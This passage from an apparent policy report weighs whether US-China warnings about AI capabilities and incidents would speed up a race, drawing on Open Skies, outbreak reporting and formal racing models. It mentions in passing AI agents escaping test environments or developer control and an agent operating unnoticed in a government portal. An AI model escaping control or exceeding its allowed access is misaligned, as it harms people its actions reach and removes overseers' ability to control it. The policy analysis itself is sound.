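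But the convention covers incidents, so it does not require a state to report a new reactor design, or a dangerous weakness that has not yet caused or threatened a release. Reporting other nuclear accidents is optional, since states "may notify" them. The US-China announcements similarly cover AI incidents and leave out capability crossings. A convention on this model would therefore help most with the control part of the fact, and would not require a laboratory's government to reveal anything about its lead beyond what the incident disclosed.

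### The Open Skies Treaty

Members of the Open Skies Treaty argued for decades about what an official source adds for states that already have better ones, though the treaty is about routine transparency rather than warnings. The treaty, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, lets members fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over each other's entire territory. The observing state gives 72 hours' notice, officials from the observed state take part in the flight, and any member can buy copies of the images. Members had made about 1,500 flights by October 2019.

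When the United States signed the Open Skies Treaty, most analysts expected the flights to provide little information that satellites did not already supply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020). The treaty limits ordinary cameras to a resolution of 30 centimetres, enough to see military forces but not the details of their electronics. Commercial satellites later caught up. The Jamestown Foundation's *Washington Pulls out of Open Skies Treaty, Distressing Allies but Pleasing Moscow* noted that images from one of them, WorldView-3, have a resolution of 31 centimetres. States also receive 72 hours' notice, which gives them time to suspend an exercise they want to hide.

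The United States announced its withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty in May 2020. Davis's *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* records that it mainly cited Russian violations. The German research institute SWP mentions a further argument, that American satellites could produce better results. Germany, France and nine other European states publicly defended the treaty the same day.

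Both sides could be right, because the members had very different sources. Most had no observation satellites, and George Shultz, a former US secretary of state, argued that for them Open Skies was "their only means of alleviating security concerns through timely overhead imagery". *Turbulence in arms control*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, made the same distinction and noted that Finland flew every year, particularly over Russia. Finland might have learned a good deal from a photograph of a Russian base that gave the United States no new information.

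The objection that Europeans could buy commercial satellite images instead of relying on Open Skies Treaty flights has some force, and it grew stronger as those images improved. The European Leadership Network, a think tank, answered that it can be unclear where commercial images came from. Treaty members inspected and certified each other's cameras, and the observed state had its own copy of the data. It would be hard for Russia to claim that a photograph was forged if its officers had been on the aircraft that took it. A secret satellite image might be sharper, but a government that published it would reveal what its satellite could do. Ukraine used these advantages in 2014, when it invited flights to help monitor activity along its border with Russia.

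The flights are the clearest support in the five cases for the view that confirming a known fact matters. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States flew over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia flew over it, despite having the best satellites. It may have done so partly to share aircraft and images with allies or to show support for them, so the number of flights does not prove that American analysts learned anything from the pictures.

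President Eisenhower first proposed Open Skies in 1955, before there were satellites, when its observation flights would have revealed a lot. The Soviet Union refused because it considered the flights espionage and thought the United States would gain more from them. When President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, both countries had satellites, and they reached an agreement. The end of the Cold War probably explains most of the change, but the sequence also fits the idea that governments accept transparency more readily when it would reveal little new. States might likewise find it easiest to agree on an AI channel for facts their rivals already know.

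### Disease outbreaks

Unofficial sources often publicise an outbreak before the affected government does. *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* measured the time from an outbreak's estimated start to its first public report. From 1996 to 2006, outbreaks first reported by nongovernmental sources became public an average of 10 days sooner than those first reported by governments. The difference was not statistically significant, which the study attributed to a lack of data. The two groups also contained different outbreaks, and journalists may be quicker to notice more visible kinds. Governments became significantly faster at reporting outbreaks over the period.

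The ten-day figure measures when the public could know, and the World Health Organization (WHO) may have known earlier. A government can tell WHO in confidence, just as it might use a private AI channel. But WHO also looks for outbreaks without waiting for governments to report them. *International Epidemic Intelligence at the Institut de Veille Sanitaire, France*, a study of French disease monitoring, found that the Global Public Health Intelligence Network, which scans the news media, was the most productive and fastest source. However, the network's signals were unverified media reports, and staff had to screen 500 to 2,000 of them every day.

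*Rumors of disease in the global village* (Grein, Kamara and colleagues, 2000) describes how WHO checks reports of outbreaks. Two reasons for checking are to start control measures quickly and to identify false reports before they do a country unnecessary economic harm. A rumour of plague can stop trade and tourism even if it is false.

Between July 1997 and July 1999, WHO put 246 outbreaks on a weekly list for health officials. According to *Rumors of disease in the global village*, it also followed up 69 other events that had first seemed internationally important. It left 58 off the list because they did not meet the criteria for an outbreak or for international importance, found that four had no substance, and could not reach a conclusion on seven. WHO verified most reports within a few days and important ones usually within 48 hours.

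If all 246 listed outbreaks were real, only about 1% of the reports were false. WHO still has good reason to ask governments, because the four false reports were of diseases for which a mistaken alarm could be very damaging. Two were of smallpox, which the world had eradicated, one was of yellow fever, and one was of viral haemorrhagic fever, the group that includes Ebola.

WHO also learns more from confirmation when the claim seemed unlikely. Suppose, using invented figures, that it gives a report of cholera a 95% chance of being true and a report of smallpox a 0.1% chance. Confirmation would add 0.07 bits of information to the cholera report and 10 bits to the smallpox report. A government's denial of the smallpox report would add almost nothing, unless WHO suspected a cover-up. Rumours about AI may vary in the same way. An official statement would add little to a report that a new model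 is better at programming, but a great deal to an anonymous claim that a model had escaped its developer's control.

The 2005 revision of the International Health Regulations lets WHO use unofficial information to ask a government for verification, even if that government has reported nothing. In a simple warning channel, the recipient has to wait for the sender to speak. The revision also gives governments less reason to hide an outbreak that WHO has probably heard about. That may be part of why they report faster, although they were already improving before the revision took effect.

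The outbreaks support the view that outsiders often know first, but only that an outbreak has occurred. WHO's *Alert and response* lists helping countries respond among WHO's current duties, and WHO would struggle to help a government that denied having an outbreak. A government's confirmation therefore affects WHO's ability to help, as well as its beliefs about the outbreak.

### Where AI differs

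In four of the five cases, outsiders could examine some physical trace, such as radioactive dust, anthrax victims, tanks near a border or sick patients. The Manhattan Project was harder to observe from outside, which is one reason Soviet spies were so valuable. Software leaves no similar trace, so no instrument in China could have detected that Anthropic's staff had begun to use Claude Mythos Preview.

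An AI incident can leave traces in computer logs, but they may be harder to interpret than fallout. Swedish scientists knew within hours that a reactor had caused the radiation. Hugging Face could not tell who had attacked it, and Australia did not notice the agent in the Medicare portal. A recipient can therefore probably learn less on its own about an AI incident, particularly a small one, than the Chernobyl analogy suggests.

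A capability can also exist before anyone uses it. An atomic bomb requires a large industrial effort and a test that people can see for miles, and an outbreak becomes known when people fall ill. But a model might be able to find flaws in every major operating system for weeks before anyone asks it to try. Until someone does, there is no event to detect, and even the developer may not know that the capability exists. Of the five cases, the biological weapons programme comes closest, because its laboratories looked civilian and the weapons could sit unused. But an accident at Sverdlovsk gave the West a clue, and the programme took years to build, whereas Mythos was public within weeks of its first wide internal use.

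Other differences make AI easier to monitor. AI companies sell access to their models and compete to announce what the models can do, whereas the Soviet Union did not sell samples of its anthrax or publish test results on it. The biological weapons case may therefore overstate how long a typical AI capability would stay secret. It is a better guide to capabilities that a company or government has decided not to sell.

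The cases are also better evidence about incidents than about a race. Only Potsdam and the Soviet biological weapons programme involved an advantage that a rival might try to match, unlike a cholera outbreak or a damaged reactor. Truman was deliberately vague at Potsdam, and the Soviet government lied about its programme. The historical record therefore provides little evidence of how a rival responds to a full and truthful account of a new capability.

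Finally, historians can study these five cases because the facts came out. Secrets that a state kept successfully are missing, as are private warnings that both governments kept secret. This probably makes outside sources look more effective than they are, since in each case a spy, a defector, an instrument or a journalist eventually succeeded.

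## Whether a warning that reveals little can still speed up a race

The argument that warnings do not fuel a race has four steps:

1. Rivals already know roughly where the frontier is.
2. A warning therefore adds little to what they believe.
3. Because it adds little, it hardly changes what they do.
4. Because it hardly changes what they do, it does not speed up the race.

The evidence so far concerns the first two steps, which hold better for released models than for unreleased ones. Someone could accept both steps and still reject the third or the fourth.

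### From a small change in belief to a change in behaviour

The third step can fail when a government is close to a decision. In the earlier example, each recipient started an emergency programme once it thought a crossing was more than 70% likely. A vague message that moves a recipient from 69% to 71% is enough to start the programme, though it carries only about 0.001 bits. A message that moves a recipient from 20% to 60% carries 0.55 bits, about 400 times as much, but leaves it below the 70% threshold, so the programme does not start.

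Few governments will be that close to a decision when a warning arrives, and a government that adjusts its spending gradually will respond to a small piece of news with a small change. The third step is therefore usually right, but senders can't be sure it holds in a particular case, because they don't know how close the recipient is to acting.

The fourth step has a different weakness, because the sender can speed up too. If American officials believed that a warning had given away their lead, they might tell their laboratories to hurry before China caught up, even if Chinese analysts had learned nothing from the message. Truman underestimated what Stalin knew, and a future sender could make the opposite mistake. China might then respond to the American acceleration, which would be real. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that one side's racing makes its opponents more likely to race,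 and in this case the warning would have started the process.

A recipient can also react to a warning in harmless or helpful ways that do not involve racing, such as replacing its routers or testing its own models more carefully.

### Why send a warning that adds nothing?

If a warning is safe because the rival already knew everything in it, there seems to be no reason to send it. Defenders of warnings can no longer make that argument for safety once a warning tells the rival something new.

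The best answer is the narrower claim that a warning can tell a recipient a lot about the danger, which it needs to know to protect itself, but little about the level, date and method, which it would need to know to catch up.

There is a Cold War precedent for separating the two. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) explain in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the United States could share the designs because both countries gained from preventing accidents and because the early devices were simple enough to describe without giving away weapons secrets.

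AI safety methods may be harder to separate from capability. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a safety technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers but also improves its performance. Similarly, a laboratory that could keep its agents under control could trust them with more work. A warning that explained how the laboratory had regained control of a runaway agent might therefore help the recipient deploy more agents of its own. A warning that said only that control had been lost would reveal less, but a recipient with the same problem would probably want the solution most.

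### The mere fact of success

Another objection is that a rival may need no details. If it is unsure whether something is possible, news that someone has done it can be enough to redirect its effort.

Suppose a programme to build a capability would cost 4 units and be worth 10 if the capability were achievable. A government that sees a 30% chance that it is achievable expects to lose 1 unit, so it doesn't start the programme. A warning that a rival has succeeded changes the expected loss to a gain of 6 units. The government still doesn't know how the rival did it, but it now has good reason to move chips and researchers from other projects to find out.

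Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, accept that even a proof of concept can increase competition. They contrast two historical cases. South Africa built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had several more by 1990, but it hid the programme and carried out no public test, and its rivals did not race in response. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in October 1957. The US government already knew about the Soviet satellite programme but had underestimated its progress, and President Eisenhower had given the speed of the American programme a low priority. After the launch he made speed a priority again, and the first American satellite was in orbit by the end of January 1958.

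Sputnik only partly shows the effect of learning that something can be done, because the Americans also learned from the launch that they were behind. The launch was public, so Eisenhower had to answer to voters and newspapers. A confidential warning would put less pressure on the recipient's leaders.

For AI, the objection applies best to sudden jumps in capability. By the time OpenAI confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level, few analysts can have doubted that some model would soon be very good at cyberattacks. A rival would have learned more about what was possible from a warning in early March 2026 about Claude Mythos Preview, which was well above the trend.

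### A model in which knowledge is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known formal argument that information makes a race worse. In its model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability $c$, with every value between 0 and $\mu$ equally likely, and then chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

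Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at $1-e$, where $e$ stands for enmity, so a team does not care who wins when $e$ is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when $e$ is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions:

- **No information.** Nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Cutting safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises a team's chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it. But the cut also adds risk in the $1/n$ of cases that the team would have won anyway. The gain $\varepsilon se/\mu$ equals the loss $\varepsilon/n$ when $s = \mu/(en)$, so every team chooses that level, or full safety if the formula gives more than 1.
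- **Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability $x$. It chooses $s = x/(en - e + 1)$, again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the most risk.
- **Public information.** Every team knows every capability. The leader chooses $s = \Delta/e$, up to 1, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the second team. A leader with a rival close behind takes large risks, and one with a long lead takes none.

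With two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity and range of capability | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e = 1$, $\mu = 2$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| $e = 0.5$, $\mu = 2$ | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| $e = 0.5$, $\mu = 0.5$ | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Public information is usually the most dangerous, but in the last row, where enmity is moderate and capability matters less than willingness to take risks, it is safer than private information.

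This result is less bad for warnings than it looks, because the percentages are averages over all possible leads, and what a team learns about a particular lead matters more. With $e$ at 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 runs an 80% risk of disaster, and one ahead by 1 or more runs none. In this model, the dangerous news is that the race is close, whereas people who raise the racing objection usually fear that a warning will reveal how far ahead the sender is.

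The model also compares whole conditions, so how well its result applies to a warning depends on how much the warning changes what the teams know. If the first step of the argument is right and rivals already know each other's capabilities, they are already in the public condition and face whatever danger it brings, so a warning cannot move them into it. If the important facts stay inside the laboratories, a warning could move rivals part of the way toward that condition. Even then, the model matches the situation only roughly, because one warning informs one side about the other, and the model has no condition in which only one team learns its rival's capability.

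### When the stronger side can still lose

Emery-Xu and colleagues kept most of this model but changed one assumption. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Research involves luck, so they let the weaker performer win sometimes. If two states have performance levels $k_i$ and $k_j$ (capability minus safety, as before), the first wins with probability

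$$P_i = \frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i} + e^{mk_j}}$$

Here $e$ is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and no longer stands for enmity. The new quantity $m$ is the race's decisiveness, or how reliably better performance brings victory. Suppose two states perform equally well, and then one raises its performance by 0.1 by cutting safety. If $m$ is 2, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55%. If $m$ is 20, the chance rises to 88%. As $m$ grows without limit, the chance approaches 100%, as in the earlier model.

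This changes the result, making public information more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. In the paper's simulation, the order switches when $m$ is about 6. With public information, states that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. As decisiveness falls, cutting safety improves a state's chance of winning by less, so close rivals have less reason to do it and this risk falls quickly. With private information, much of the risk comes from weak states that gamble because they fear they are behind, and that risk falls more slowly. The two papers agree that the race is at least as safe when states know no one's capability, even their own, as when each knows only its own.

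The missile race of the late 1950s shows how private information can be dangerous. Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds by 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the race might not have happened if the Soviet Union had credibly shared its real capabilities. A truthful report would have revealed a great deal, and it would have calmed the United States because the Soviet Union had fewer missiles than the Americans estimated.

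This is one of four cases chosen to illustrate the model, so it shows how the mechanism could work more than how often it does. Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe an earlier model in which a larger gap between competitors raises the risk if they are very hostile and lowers it if they are not. *Safety Not Guaranteed* similarly finds that a laggard facing a moderately hostile competitor will not use a risky technology until it has caught up. Telling a rival that it is far behind may therefore be safe unless the two are very hostile.

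It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology improves on an existing one and researchers know what produces progress. That describes much of frontier AI in 2026 fairly well, which makes the pessimistic result more relevant. But the models assume a single finish line. If followers keep catching up within several months, a small lead may not bring a lasting advantage.

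Both basic models also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, although AI systems have already caused harm during testing. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's choices affect safety too, the risk rose in all three conditions, because each state gained less from its own caution. This strengthens the case for warnings about control, since in such a race the sender's accidents can harm the recipient whether or not the recipient is winning.

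### When rivals can watch and respond

In these models, each side chooses its level of safety once. Real governments and companies can slow down, see whether their rivals do the same, and speed up again if they don't. Information can then help them cooperate.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster can strike and end both firms' profits. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves so that capability never overtakes safety. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

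In one version, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay, when the rival deploys its model. A firm that secretly breaks the pace can build a lead before the other responds, and a longer delay allows a bigger lead. The firms cannot sustain pacing if the risk of disaster is low, can sustain it only with a delay below a certain limit if the risk is intermediate, and can sustain it with any delay if the risk is high.

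Mythos's 42 days of internal use before its announcement were a delay of this kind. A channel that reported unreleased capabilities could shorten the delay and make restraint easier. But a laboratory secretly breaking an agreed pace would be the least likely to report itself, so the result supports reliable monitoring more than voluntary warnings. Transparency makes pacing possible, but Fudenberg and Koh find that both firms may still race even when the delay is very short.

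*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a contrary result, that more uncertainty about relative capability widens the range of cases where a moratorium is stable. Results differ partly because the models differ in how rivals can use information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team can use knowledge of its rival only to decide how much risk to run. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can also use it to check that the other is keeping to the pace. Whether a warning calms a race may therefore depend on whether the two governments have agreed on anything that the warning could help them check. The US-China channel includes no limit on AI development, so for now it is closer to the situation in *Racing to the Precipice*.

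### What it costs to reassure a rival

If the two governments agreed to report capability crossings, each would want to know that the other was not hiding any. In the earlier example, the confident recipient stood down only if it believed that the sender reported at least about 74% of crossings. A sender could try to convince the recipient by letting it look inside the sender's laboratories, but the recipient would see more than the crossings.

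Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency-security trade-off. An agreement to limit weapons has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must make cheating likely enough to be discovered, and it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would gain by exploiting what it learned. If $\tau$ is the probability that monitoring detects cheating, an agreement needs

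$$\tau_{\min} \le \tau \le \tau_{\max}$$

where $\tau_{\min}$ is the least that reassures one side and $\tau_{\max}$ is the most that the other can safely allow. If the first is 60% and the second 80%, there is room for a deal. If the second is only 40%, no inspection scheme will satisfy both, even if neither state intends to cheat. Without the trade-off, Coe and Vaynman show, the two sides could always find a level of monitoring that supported a deal.

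Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow it. The obstruction left other governments unsure that the programmes had ended, and this contributed to the 2003 war.

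The trade-off is worst when a state keeps other secrets in the same place as the monitored item, and when that item is small or looks civilian. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons. A frontier AI laboratory is difficult on both counts because the computers that hold a dangerous model may also hold commercial products and military work.

Good spying reduces the need for inspections. Between the world wars, governments limited the building of large warships but not armies or air forces, partly because spies could count the ships. If rivals already know what a warning would tell them, a promise to report crossings would be easier to enforce, because each side could check the other's reports without inspections.

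A warning channel requires much less access than an inspection, but Coe and Vaynman point out that even voluntary reports can reveal more than the sender intended. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) makes the broader point that the information a state uses to monitor an agreement can also give it a military advantage. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies this to an arrangement in which the United States and China warn each other before large AI training runs. A series of narrow reports could reveal how often a laboratory experiments, especially if the recipient combined them with satellite images and hiring records. The recipient could also store the reports and analyse them later with better AI.

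The same applies to warnings about crossings. If four bare warnings arrived at intervals of eight, five and three months, the recipient could infer from the timing alone that the sender was speeding up.

Daley fears a vicious circle in which a government worried about leaks restricts what it reports, leaving its rival less certain. The rival then demands more access, which worries the first government more. He suggests a channel that separates the information a recipient needs from everything else and lets the sender check what the recipient has collected and kept. He admits that nobody has shown this would work against a hostile state. He also doubts that a leading state would join such an arrangement if it expected its short lead to become permanent.

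### Three wordings of one warning

The sender controls how much a warning says. Suppose that an American laboratory has a model that can attack network equipment unaided, and that a copy of it escaped its test environment before staff shut it down. Washington could choose among three messages to a foreign government:

- **Bare.** "An AI model on our side has crossed a cyber threshold."
- **Protective.** The same, plus the news that a copy escaped and is now shut down, the kind of router that the model can break into, and advice to isolate those routers.
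- **Full.** All of that, plus the laboratory's test report, with scores, dates and a description of how the testers set the model up.

The table uses invented figures to compare what each part would add for two recipients. The well-informed recipient is 90% sure of a crossing and 90% sure that any crossing would be in cyberattacks. It has narrowed the level and the date to two possibilities each. The poorly informed recipient puts the chance of a crossing at 20% and considers four fields, eight levels and four dates equally likely. Both put the chance of a loss of control at 25% and consider 16 kinds of equipment equally likely to be at risk. Both also consider 16 possible methods equally likely, which the test report narrows to four.

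| Part of the fact | First included in | Well-informed recipient | Poorly informed recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | Bare | 0.15 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Field | Bare | 0.15 bits | 2 bits |
| Control | Protective | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Equipment at risk | Protective | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| Level | Full | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| Date | Full | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Method | Full | 2 bits | 2 bits |

The bare wording gives the well-informed recipient 0.3 bits of information and the poorly informed one 4.3 bits. The protective wording gives them 6.3 and 10.3 bits respectively, and the full report gives them 10.3 and 17.3. These totals assume that the parts are independent, although in practice a recipient could also infer something about the model's level from news of an escape.

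The bare wording is a poor choice for either recipient, even though it looks the most cautious. A well-informed recipient learns almost nothing from it. A poorly informed one learns that a rival has succeeded, which is the fact most likely to start an emergency programme, but gets no help in protecting a network. The recipient also has to guess how far past the threshold the model has gone, and American estimates of Soviet missiles show how wrong such guesses can be.

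The protective wording is better for both recipients. For the well-informed one, 6 of the 6.3 bits concern the danger. The poorly informed one still learns of the crossing, which careful phrasing can't prevent if the message mentions it. A sender very worried about this could report only the flaw in the routers and not mention the AI model. The recipient could then fix the routers without learning about the sender's lead, but it wouldn't know that an AI system might attack much faster than human hackers do.

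The full report is hard to justify as a warning. Most of what it adds to the protective wording would help a rival measure the sender's lead, and some would help the rival copy the work. The exception is when the recipient greatly overestimates the sender, because accurate scores might reassure it if it believed them.

Bucknall and colleagues reach a similar ranking by a different method. They ask whether cooperating on a given kind of safety research would advance AI capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets or allow sabotage. They judge the risk to be lower for methods of verifying claims about AI systems and for shared protocols, which mostly consist of what everyone already knows. Shared infrastructure and joint evaluations of models are harder, partly because tests for chemical, biological or nuclear dangers can involve sensitive information. These conclusions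 rest on expert judgement rather than measurement, and they do not imply that rivals should avoid the harder areas.

The full report falls under evaluations. The format of a protective warning falls under protocols, for which Bucknall and colleagues suggest a common definition of an AI incident and rules on what information to share with whom. The United States and China could agree on a form before either had anything to report. A fixed form would also limit what a recipient could infer from the sender's wording, because a blank space for the model's level would mean the same thing every time.
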